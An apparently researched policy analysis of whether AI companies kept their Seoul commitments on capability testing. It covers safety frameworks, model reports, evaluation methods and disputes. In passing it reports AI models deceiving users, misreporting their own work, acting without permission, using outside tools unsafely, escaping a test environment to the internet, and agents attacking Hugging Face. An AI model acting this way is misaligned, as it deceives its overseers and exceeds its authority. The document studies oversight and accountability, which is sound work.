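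## Capability testing at AI companies, release by release

Outside evaluators do not yet have the access these proposals would give them, so most of the record on capability testing comes from documents developers publish. The easiest promise to check is the Seoul signatories' promise to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France.

### How many signatories have a framework

METR's December 2025 list had twelve signatories with a framework, six without one, and two, IBM and Samsung, with something different. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports eight signatories without a framework, which matches the total of METR's last two groups. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai).

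Twelve of the twenty companies, or 60 percent, had a framework. Two of the twelve, Nvidia and Magic, joined only in February 2025. Of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, ten had a framework, or 63 percent. The rate depends more on what counts as a framework than on which of these two groups is used.

| Companies counted as having a framework | Of the original 16 | Of all 20 |
|---|---|---|
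| METR's twelve | 10 (63%) | 12 (60%) |
| METR's twelve, IBM and Samsung | 12 (75%) | 14 (70%) |
| METR's twelve, IBM, Samsung and Z.ai | 13 (81%) | 15 (75%) |

Z.ai appears in the last row because the Future of Life Institute's comparison *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (November 2025) lists Z.ai's framework as published. In its July 2026 index, the institute states that Z.ai has no framework and urges it to publish one. The institute probably changed its view of what qualifies as a framework, since the study of Chinese companies had found none at Z.ai in November 2025.

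Another figure in circulation is 12 out of 16, or 75 percent, which Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, gives for December 2024. It appears to divide METR's twelve companies, which include Nvidia and Magic, by the original sixteen signatories, which don't. Counting IBM and Samsung instead gives a valid 12 out of 16, but not for that date. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks and noted that more than half had announced theirs in 2025, so at most five of those twelve can have had one by the end of 2024.

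The July 2026 index covers seven of the twenty signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks, and Z.ai and Mistral did not. If nothing had changed at the other thirteen, the number of signatories with frameworks was still twelve, seventeen months after the deadline.

These counts do not show how late a framework was or how much it left open. xAI had only a draft until August 2025. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta promised some security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable".

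### Seven flagship models

The Future of Life Institute compared what companies tested by reviewing developers' reports on their flagship models up to 3 June 2026. Seven of those models belong to Seoul signatories. In the table below, "AI research" means tests of whether a model could speed up or take over the work of building better AI. "Misalignment" means tests of whether it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for instance by deceiving them. The last column is a judgement based on how much the developer disclosed about its methods, comparisons and thresholds.

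| Model | Report | Dangers with reported tests | Outside testers before release | Enough to judge the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | System card | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | UK AI Security Institute | Mostly |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | System card | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | Mostly |
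| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Model card | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Partly; the methods are in a report on an earlier model |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Safety report | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and five others | Mostly |
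| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Model card | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception | None named | Partly; no risk level assigned |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Technical report | None described | None | No |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | None cited | None described | None named | No |

Five of the seven developers reported tests for dangerous capabilities. According to the institute, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but gave no details of those evaluations. Z.ai's technical report includes a score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI can find weaknesses in real open-source software. Anthropic used CyberGym to assess the danger from Opus 4.7, but Z.ai reported its score only as a measure of ability and drew no conclusion about safety from it.

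A test is most informative if the company releases the version it tested, because further training can add abilities or weaken safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the versions they tested. Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of evaluations, though it described the changes. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card cites a longer report on Gemini 3 Pro for details of the evaluations, so readers have to assume that Google tested the newer model in much the same way.

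The institute compared the reports' contents, not their timing. Some reports came out on time. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 is dated 17 November 2025, the day of the launch, and OpenAI released its safety report for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex together with the model (Fortune, 2026). Checking only flagship models can miss gaps. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version.

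Knowing who the outside testers were tells readers little about how freely they could work. OpenAI and Google both told the institute that no evaluator had continuous access for longer than two to three weeks before release. OpenAI gave some evaluators a version of GPT-5.5 that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests, and Google switched off the filters relevant to each evaluator's subject. Each company had the final say over what its own reports included about the results. OpenAI's evaluators also need its approval to publish their findings before release, but they can test the released model and publish freely.

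Some outside evaluators also have financial ties to the companies. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, whatever their results, and lists the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it. Meta's eight outside organisations included Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49 percent stake in 2025.

### How a weak test can make a model look safe

A capability test can only find what testers draw out of the model, a process researchers call elicitation. A model that has learned to refuse questions about weapons will fail a weapons test by refusing, and a careless tester will record that it lacks the knowledge. Someone who later gets around the refusals can still get that knowledge from the model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI therefore ran some of their tests on versions with the refusals removed or reduced.

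The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 20 percent of its attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others:

chance of at least one success in 12 attempts = 1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93

A model can score 20 percent when testers count single attempts and 93 percent when they count at least one success in twelve. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can easily retry. OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in twelve attempts, while Anthropic scored Opus 4.7 on CyberGym by single attempts. Meta reported results for between one and thirty attempts on another benchmark. A reader who compares the percentages without checking the number of attempts could easily rank the models wrongly.

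Letting a model reason for longer doesn't always improve its performance. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyber tasks with Deep Think, a longer-reasoning mode, than without it. Google had tested both modes and concluded that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold, an early warning set below the level at which Google considers the capability dangerous. A company that tested only the supposedly stronger mode might have missed that the model had reached the threshold.

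Even when a test is well run, readers can misjudge a model's score if they don't know how people do on the same test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model has to work out what went wrong in laboratory procedures that experts wrote. Twelve people with PhDs took the same test, and a score of 36.4 percent was at the 80th percentile. A reader who didn't know this would think a model that scored 40 percent had done badly, when it had outperformed most of the twelve.

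Answering questions is easier than working at a laboratory bench, where much of the skill is never written down. The most direct check is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised uplift trial in a real laboratory, giving novices either AI models or only the internet. One of the models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google later used preliminary results from the trial in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, though a newer model may help novices more than the one tested did. Anthropic ran uplift trials for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's reports have mentioned no randomised trial since the one on GPT-5.

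A test also needs a stated threshold, or no result can count as a failure. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than before but assigned it no risk level, so readers can't tell what scores would have led xAI to act. The institute's reviewers complained that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

Old tests stop being useful as models improve. Opus 4.7 solved 96 percent of the hacking challenges in one standard set on the first attempt, and Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had mastered nearly all tests of this type. Such tests can no longer distinguish a fairly dangerous model from a very dangerous one, so companies rely more on judgement. Anthropic based its conclusion that Opus 4.7 was not close to replacing its researchers partly on the impressions of the employee responsible for its framework, who had talked to colleagues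 and watched how they worked. Those impressions may be accurate, but outsiders can't repeat the assessment.

When evidence is weak, the outcome depends on where the burden of proof lies. Meta treated Muse Spark as high-risk for chemical and biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help an attacker. Under this rule, an inconclusive test leads to more safeguards. On misalignment, OpenAI instead concluded that it had no evidence that GPT-5.5 had misaligned tendencies or enough autonomy to sabotage the company's research. A test too weak to find anything would support release by that standard. OpenAI had looked for such evidence, and Apollo Research's separate tests found no substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm than with earlier models. But the conclusion depends on the quality of those tests, and OpenAI's internal ones found GPT-5.5 slightly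 more misaligned than its predecessors.

### Three disputes

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model report about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. It had earlier said that the March release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that it planned to publish a report when the model became generally available.

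The Seoul commitments call for public transparency but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so a delay of three weeks probably doesn't break them. A late report also doesn't show that the testing was late. But Google itself chose the label "experimental", and ordinary users could still use the model. If a company can postpone its report by calling a public release experimental, people may use a model for as long as the company likes before learning what the tests found.

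A second dispute concerns government testing. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet provided access. Computer Weekly cited that report a month later in *AI Seoul Summit*. When the magazine raised this with the British government, a spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" and did not address the missing access.

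The institute had much better access by 2026, at least at two companies. It tested Opus 4.7 before release for cyber capabilities and misaligned behaviour, and could read all of the model's written reasoning. It also tested GPT-5.5, and OpenAI showed it prototypes of safeguards and non-public details of its monitoring. Google and Meta did not name the institute among the outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark. They may not have given it access, or the testing may have stayed confidential. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer not to have their full findings published, and gave government testing as an example.

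The most recent dispute is about whether OpenAI followed its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with a California law. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each risk, with different safeguards for each tier. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, had found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

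OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the new document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. The Midas Project answered that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. That omission was awkward because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

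The complaint has strong evidence that the tiers are missing, which anyone can check by reading the system cards. It doesn't establish that OpenAI failed to test for the underlying danger. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reported new alignment tests and found that the model respected security boundaries and stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor did. Such tests are relevant to loss of control. But the tiers were supposed to determine which safeguards a model needed, and showing that a model improved on its predecessor doesn't establish which safeguards it needs.

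The Midas Project had earlier complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's decision to rate the model as highly capable in cybersecurity should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI told Fortune that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

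That makes it hard to call the release a clear breach. It also shows how much freedom a company has when it writes a promise, interprets it, and publishes the interpretation on release day.

### Tests that changed a decision

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out from its internal tests that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. In response, the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). On 1 September, it decided to restrict who could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). It released GPT-6 Astra within days, with a rating of critical. It had also trained the model to refuse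 a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk.

OpenAI still released the model, but the tests changed the conditions under which it worked on the model and offered it to the public. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. In her view, companies need enough time to reach a reasonable standard of safety, rather than a delay of fixed length. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take that time in future, and noted that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI.

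Four weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. It had planned to release the model, which was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to focus on making later, more capable models safer. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident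 that it had additional safeguards.

This is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a commercially valuable release. It is close to the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. But the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed measured honesty and obedience, not the ability to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Outsiders also can't match Jain's "bar" to a published threshold, so they can't tell whether OpenAI was applying its framework or making a separate judgement. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, because customers won't trust an agent that misreports its own work.

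Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted a way to find out how companies make such decisions, and argued that the decisions should not depend solely on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate whether to withhold it. He added that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

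In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, because it wanted more time to test high-risk areas, not because of a bad result. Its head of research, Aidan Clark, said such a model can't be withdrawn once it is out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

Anthropic could not be confident that Opus 4.7 fell below its threshold for helping with known biological and chemical weapons, so it required stronger protections for the model. It also experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities during training. Meta released Muse Spark only with safeguards that, by its own assessment, reduced the chemical and biological risk from high to moderate or lower. Both companies tested the model, compared the result with a threshold, and added protections, as the Seoul commitments describe.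 Each developer also judged whether its own protections were sufficient, so neither case shows that they were.

The effect of a test also depends on who can overrule the testers. Even an excellent test may change nothing if the people responsible for revenue make the final decision. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the internal group that advises on safety. The institute could not tell which body, if any, could halt a release at Google DeepMind without senior executives' agreement.

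Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. None of the pledges' red-teaming provisions states how securely a company must run its tests.

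### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

A single documented case can prove that a company broke or kept a promise. Anyone can see that the risk tiers are missing from the system cards, and GPT-6.1 Astra was not released as planned. But these two cases don't show how often companies break or keep their promises.

The Midas Project keeps a public tracker of changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. It reports that companies consistently tend to go ahead with a launch when it conflicts with a commitment. The pattern may be real, but the group looks for violations, and its list leaves out releases that went as promised. OpenAI is prominent in the disputes partly because it releases many models and publishes detailed rules that outsiders can hold it to. Mistral has no framework with tiers, so outsiders can't accuse it of skipping one.

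A different selection effect applies to decisions to hold a model back, because outsiders usually hear of one only if the company announces it or an employee talks to a reporter. The published cases would understate how often tests work if some companies have quietly dropped dangerous models, and overstate it if others have released models after worrying results that they never published.

The institute chose the seven companies before it looked at their reports, so five out of seven flagship models can be treated as a rate. But it covers only one model each from some of the most prominent signatories and leaves out thirteen others, including Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung. Calculating a rate for all twenty would require a list like the chemical programme's, with every major model they have released since May 2024 and the dates of each release and report.

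## Whether the pledges changed how AI companies test

AI developers that tested their models as promised might have done so without a pledge. Some tests and safety frameworks came before the Seoul commitments, which are therefore unlikely to have caused them. In March 2023, before either pledge existed, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described an outside test of whether the model could copy itself. Anthropic published its safety framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. METR also cites Anthropic's report on its dangerous-capability tests of Claude 3 Opus, which is dated 19 May 2024, two days before the Seoul commitments came out.

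Google DeepMind is a borderline case because it published its first framework in May 2024, only days before the summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had been approaching companies in advance, including Chinese ones. Google signed on the day, so it probably knew what the pledge would require and may have hurried to publish its framework in time. A study that counts only changes made from the day of signing would miss such an effect.

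### Who started after the summit

Nine more companies had published frameworks by March 2025. Most of the dates below come from METR's lists, one of which survives as a copy in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. The last column shows how many of three red-teaming indicators each company passed when Wang and colleagues scored documents published by the end of 2024.

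| Company | Signed White House commitments | Signed Seoul commitments | First framework | Red-teaming indicators passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2023 | 3 |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2024 | May 2024 | 2 |
| Magic | No | February 2025 | 2024 | Not scored |
| Naver | No | May 2024 | 2024 | Not scored |
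| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | 3 February 2025 | 2 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | 8 February 2025 | 1 |
| G42 | No | May 2024 | February 2025 | Not scored |
| Cohere | September 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 | 1 |
| xAI | No | May 2024 | Draft dated 20 February 2025, final version August 2025 | Not scored |
| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | By March 2025 | 1 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 | By March 2025 | 2 |

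The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a summary of an international report, states that 12 companies published frameworks in 2025. A reader who took that literally would wrongly date even Anthropic's first framework after the Seoul summit and credit the pledge with it.

Magic is poor evidence that the pledge changed how companies test, because it wrote its framework in 2024 and didn't sign until February 2025. News of the summit might have prompted the framework, but signing the pledge couldn't have. MLex reported that Nvidia signed on the same day as Magic, three days before the summit in France. Nvidia may have signed because its framework was already nearly finished.

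Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all signed the White House commitments in 2023. By the end of 2024, each had published enough about its red-teaming to pass at least one indicator. They were doing some testing before the Seoul deadline, then, and the earlier pledge could explain it as well as the later one. None of the five passed the indicator for covering all the listed dangers, so some of that testing may have had little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

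That leaves G42, Naver and xAI, which are the best places to look for an effect because they had neither signed the White House commitments nor published a framework before Seoul. Of the three, the Future of Life Institute covers only xAI. The company finished its framework on 20 August 2025, fifteen months after it signed the pledge but in the same month that European legal duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect, so the timing doesn't suggest that the pledge was the cause.

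### What the deadline shows

At least five of the nine later frameworks date from February 2025, the month of the deadline, whereas companies that wrote frameworks purely for their own reasons would have published them at scattered times. Meta published a week before the summit in France opened on 10 February, and Microsoft published two days before it. If nine companies had each picked a day at random between the Seoul summit and the end of March 2025, the chance of five or more choosing a day in February would be about 1 in 2,000.

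Summits attract announcements even when no one has promised any, and a company may publish a framework because a rival just has. But METR's list stopped growing after the deadline, naming the same twelve companies in March and December 2025. If a general trend towards publishing frameworks had been responsible, a few more companies would probably have joined in those nine months.

The bunching is therefore fair evidence that the pledge led companies to publish documents, or at least to publish them sooner. Some might have published in the summer anyway, when the European rules arrived.

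A company's framework is much weaker evidence about its tests than about its policies. A policy team can write a framework in a few weeks, while testing a model for help with biological weapons takes specialists, secure computers and time with the model before release. In its framework, Magic promised to develop detailed tests before deploying a frontier coding model, which suggests that it didn't yet have them. Cohere's framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, so the company could follow it fully without ever testing whether its models help with biological weapons.

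METR's March 2025 comparison suggests that the later frameworks also promised less about testing.

| What the framework includes | Three earliest companies | Nine later companies |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 3 | 6 |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests | 3 | 4 |
| When or how often to test | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 3 | 5 |

Companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds, but METR found none in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. These companies may be less serious than those that adopted frameworks earlier, as was true of late adopters of executive incentive plans. Another possible explanation is that their models are well behind the frontier, so they have fewer dangers to test for.

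The Midas Project found gaps even among companies that had published on time. It reported on 19 February 2025 that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, had not met every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute still described implementation as in progress at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

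### Companies that did not sign

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the nine developers in the institute's 2026 index, never signed the Seoul commitments. Neither has a framework or reported testing its flagship model for biological, chemical or cyber dangers. Five of the seven signatories had a framework and had reported such testing.

That looks like a large effect until one subtracts what signatories had already done. Three of the seven had frameworks by the time of the summit, and five had them by 2026. The share rose by two sevenths, or 29 percentage points, while the share among non-signatories stayed at zero. The whole estimate rests on Meta and xAI. Chance could easily produce a gap this size. If five frameworks fell at random among nine companies, both non-signatories would miss out one time in six:

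chance that neither has a framework = 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/6

Adding the other thirteen signatories wouldn't help much, because so few companies are suitable for comparison. Studies of 33/50 covered thousands of plants and still reached different conclusions.

Self-selection further weakens the comparison. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, describes the Seoul participants as self-selected, and the companies that already had frameworks had the least to lose by signing. Nationality also confounds the comparison, since both non-signatories in the index, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. Among Chinese developers, signing made no visible difference. Z.ai signed but, like DeepSeek and Alibaba, has neither a framework nor reported capability tests. The other two Chinese signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI, had no framework in late 2025 either, according to *Frontier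 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

Chinese developers also work under different rules. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national regulation in China that explicitly covers catastrophic risks from advanced models, though regulators there require other kinds of security assessments. The institute suggests that Chinese companies may make few voluntary safety promises partly because they deal with their government through other channels.

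The non-signatories may also test more than they disclose. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) describes safety tests of the R1 model that DeepSeek published in *Nature* in September 2025. Those tests examined how easily users could trick the model into producing dangerous content, not what it was capable of. In *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, a person familiar with the matter told Chow that DeepSeek had also evaluated its models internally for frontier risks. DeepSeek has not published the results. Chang and Hsiao add, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, that the scope and timing of the tests are unknown.

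One anonymous source is weak evidence, but it points to a bias in any comparison based on published documents. If signatories and non-signatories test equally but only signatories publish, the pledge will appear to have increased testing when it only increased disclosure.

### A Chinese pledge modelled on Seoul

In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and fifteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which an industry alliance had organised. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists risk management teams and rigorous model testing among the promises. Singer found the wording close to that of the Seoul commitments, and in places identical, and believes that Seoul directly inspired it.

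If so, DeepSeek may have tested its models because of a promise it never signed, and comparing it with signatories would understate the effect of the Seoul pledges. Ohio's invitations had the same effect on factories that declined to join. Singer judges that most companies building powerful generative models have signed one of the two texts, which leaves very few to serve as an unaffected comparison group.

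The Chinese version, however, puts more emphasis on data security, infrastructure and open-source models, while the Seoul text centres on thresholds that a model must not cross. A government ministry also implicitly backed the Chinese version, and earlier pledges from the same alliance had led to regulation, so a Chinese company that tests more after December 2024 may be preparing for a law.

It is also unclear how seriously the companies took the promise. The organisers reissued the commitments in slightly expanded form in July 2025, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. DeepSeek's absence may mean little, since that round mostly repeated the first. At the same time, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published its own risk framework, along with results from testing Chinese and foreign models with software from Britain's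 AI Security Institute. The lab had signed nothing in Seoul, so capability testing can evidently spread beyond the developers that signed.

### When testing stopped being voluntary

The other difficulty is that governments kept changing the rules while companies were supposedly acting on their promises.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | First companies sign the White House commitments |
| October 2023 | A US executive order requires developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government |
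| May 2024 | Seoul commitments |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the federal requirements |
| February 2025 | Seoul deadline for frameworks |
| August 2025 | European Union duties for general-purpose AI models take effect |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| June 2026 | A US executive order calls for government access to top models before release |

The frameworks of February 2025 appeared just after the United States had dropped its federal requirements, so pressure from Washington doesn't readily explain them. This timing gives some support to the view that the pledge prompted them. Pressure from Europe is a more plausible alternative explanation, because the EU's AI Act had become law in 2024 and companies knew that duties for their models would follow.

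Those duties are mandatory, but the EU's Code of Practice, which most companies use to meet them, is voluntary. Its signatories promise to run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for the risks it covers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign but is still bound by the law. Under the code, companies send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain, so Mistral may have written one that the public hasn't seen.

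California went further by making companies answerable for their own promises. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text METR reproduces. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have a similar reporting rule. Because California law requires large developers to report on tests of new models from January 2026, such a report is no longer evidence that a developer kept a voluntary promise.

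Legal deadlines also prompt companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

The formally voluntary arrangement of June 2026 calls for developers to give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. But that same month, within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security. After that, any developer had a strong reason to cooperate with government testers, regardless of what it had pledged in Seoul.

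Some of these laws may be results of the pledges as well as competing explanations for changes in testing. Lawmakers in California and Europe built their rules around frameworks that companies had already begun to publish. If the lawmakers would not have done so without the Seoul commitments, part of the laws' effect should be credited to those commitments. They can't be credited with all of it, because METR had proposed the idea of a framework in 2023, before the summit.

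Companies also had their own reasons to test. OpenAI found that its o1-preview model could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and later that another system was close to giving novices meaningful help. A developer that gets results like these has reason to keep testing, if only to avoid being blamed for a disaster. Testing also became easier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a guide to biological safety tests in December 2024 and one on thresholds on 7 February 2025, according to its *Publications*. The second guide may itself have been a response to the Seoul deadline.

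The pledge's effect is easiest to isolate between late January and the end of July 2025, when neither the old American order nor the European duties applied. If a company started a new kind of capability test in those six months, that would be better evidence that the pledge mattered than a test started at any other time, though the company could already anticipate the European rules.

### A study that could answer the question

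Twenty signatories are too few for a convincing statistical estimate, but researchers could investigate each company individually to establish when it first tested for each danger and why.

The researchers would need to choose their outcome metrics before collecting any data. The main one could be the share of a company's major releases that it tested for both biological and cyber dangers before release. They would also have to define a major release in advance, for instance as any model a company markets as its best overall or its best at coding. Other useful measures are the number of days spent testing and whether testers used a version of the model with its refusals removed.

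Researchers could also compare how much the same company tests for different dangers. The White House commitments name self-replication, for example, but not manipulation. If the pledge mattered, tests for self-replication should have increased more than tests for manipulation, much as the soy moratorium mattered most on land suitable for soy. The comparison is imperfect, because governments probably listed the dangers that companies were already worried about.

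Public documents would give an outline of how testing changed, if someone has kept the old versions. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Copies of model reports also need to be saved on the day of release, so that readers don't mistake later additions for tests the company had reported at launch.

The most valuable evidence is in the companies' internal records. Test logs, computing bills and contracts with outside biologists all carry dates, and nobody produced them to impress the public. Researchers would need only the date of each test, the model and the danger it concerned, so a company could withhold the results, which are the sensitive part. Using these records would also make it fairer to compare signatories with non-signatories. If DeepSeek agreed to take part, its unpublished tests would count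 the same as OpenAI's published ones.

The date a company started testing doesn't show why it started, so researchers should also interview the people who set up the testing, including those who have since left. They could ask who proposed the first test, who objected, and what reason the team gave when it asked for money. People tend to remember their own part in events as more important than it was, so a policy director may credit the pledge she negotiated while a scientist credits his own warnings. A 2024 budget request that mentions the Seoul deadline would be stronger evidence than either recollection.

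Finally, the researchers should state in advance what result would count against the pledge having changed testing. If it did change testing, some companies should have started new capability tests after signing and before August 2025, and their internal documents from the time should give the pledge as a reason. The evidence would count against the pledge if G42, Naver and xAI began testing before they signed or only as the European duties took effect, and if Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were running the same tests in March 2025 as a year earlier. In that case, the Seoul commitments would have led companies to publish new documents but not to run new tests.
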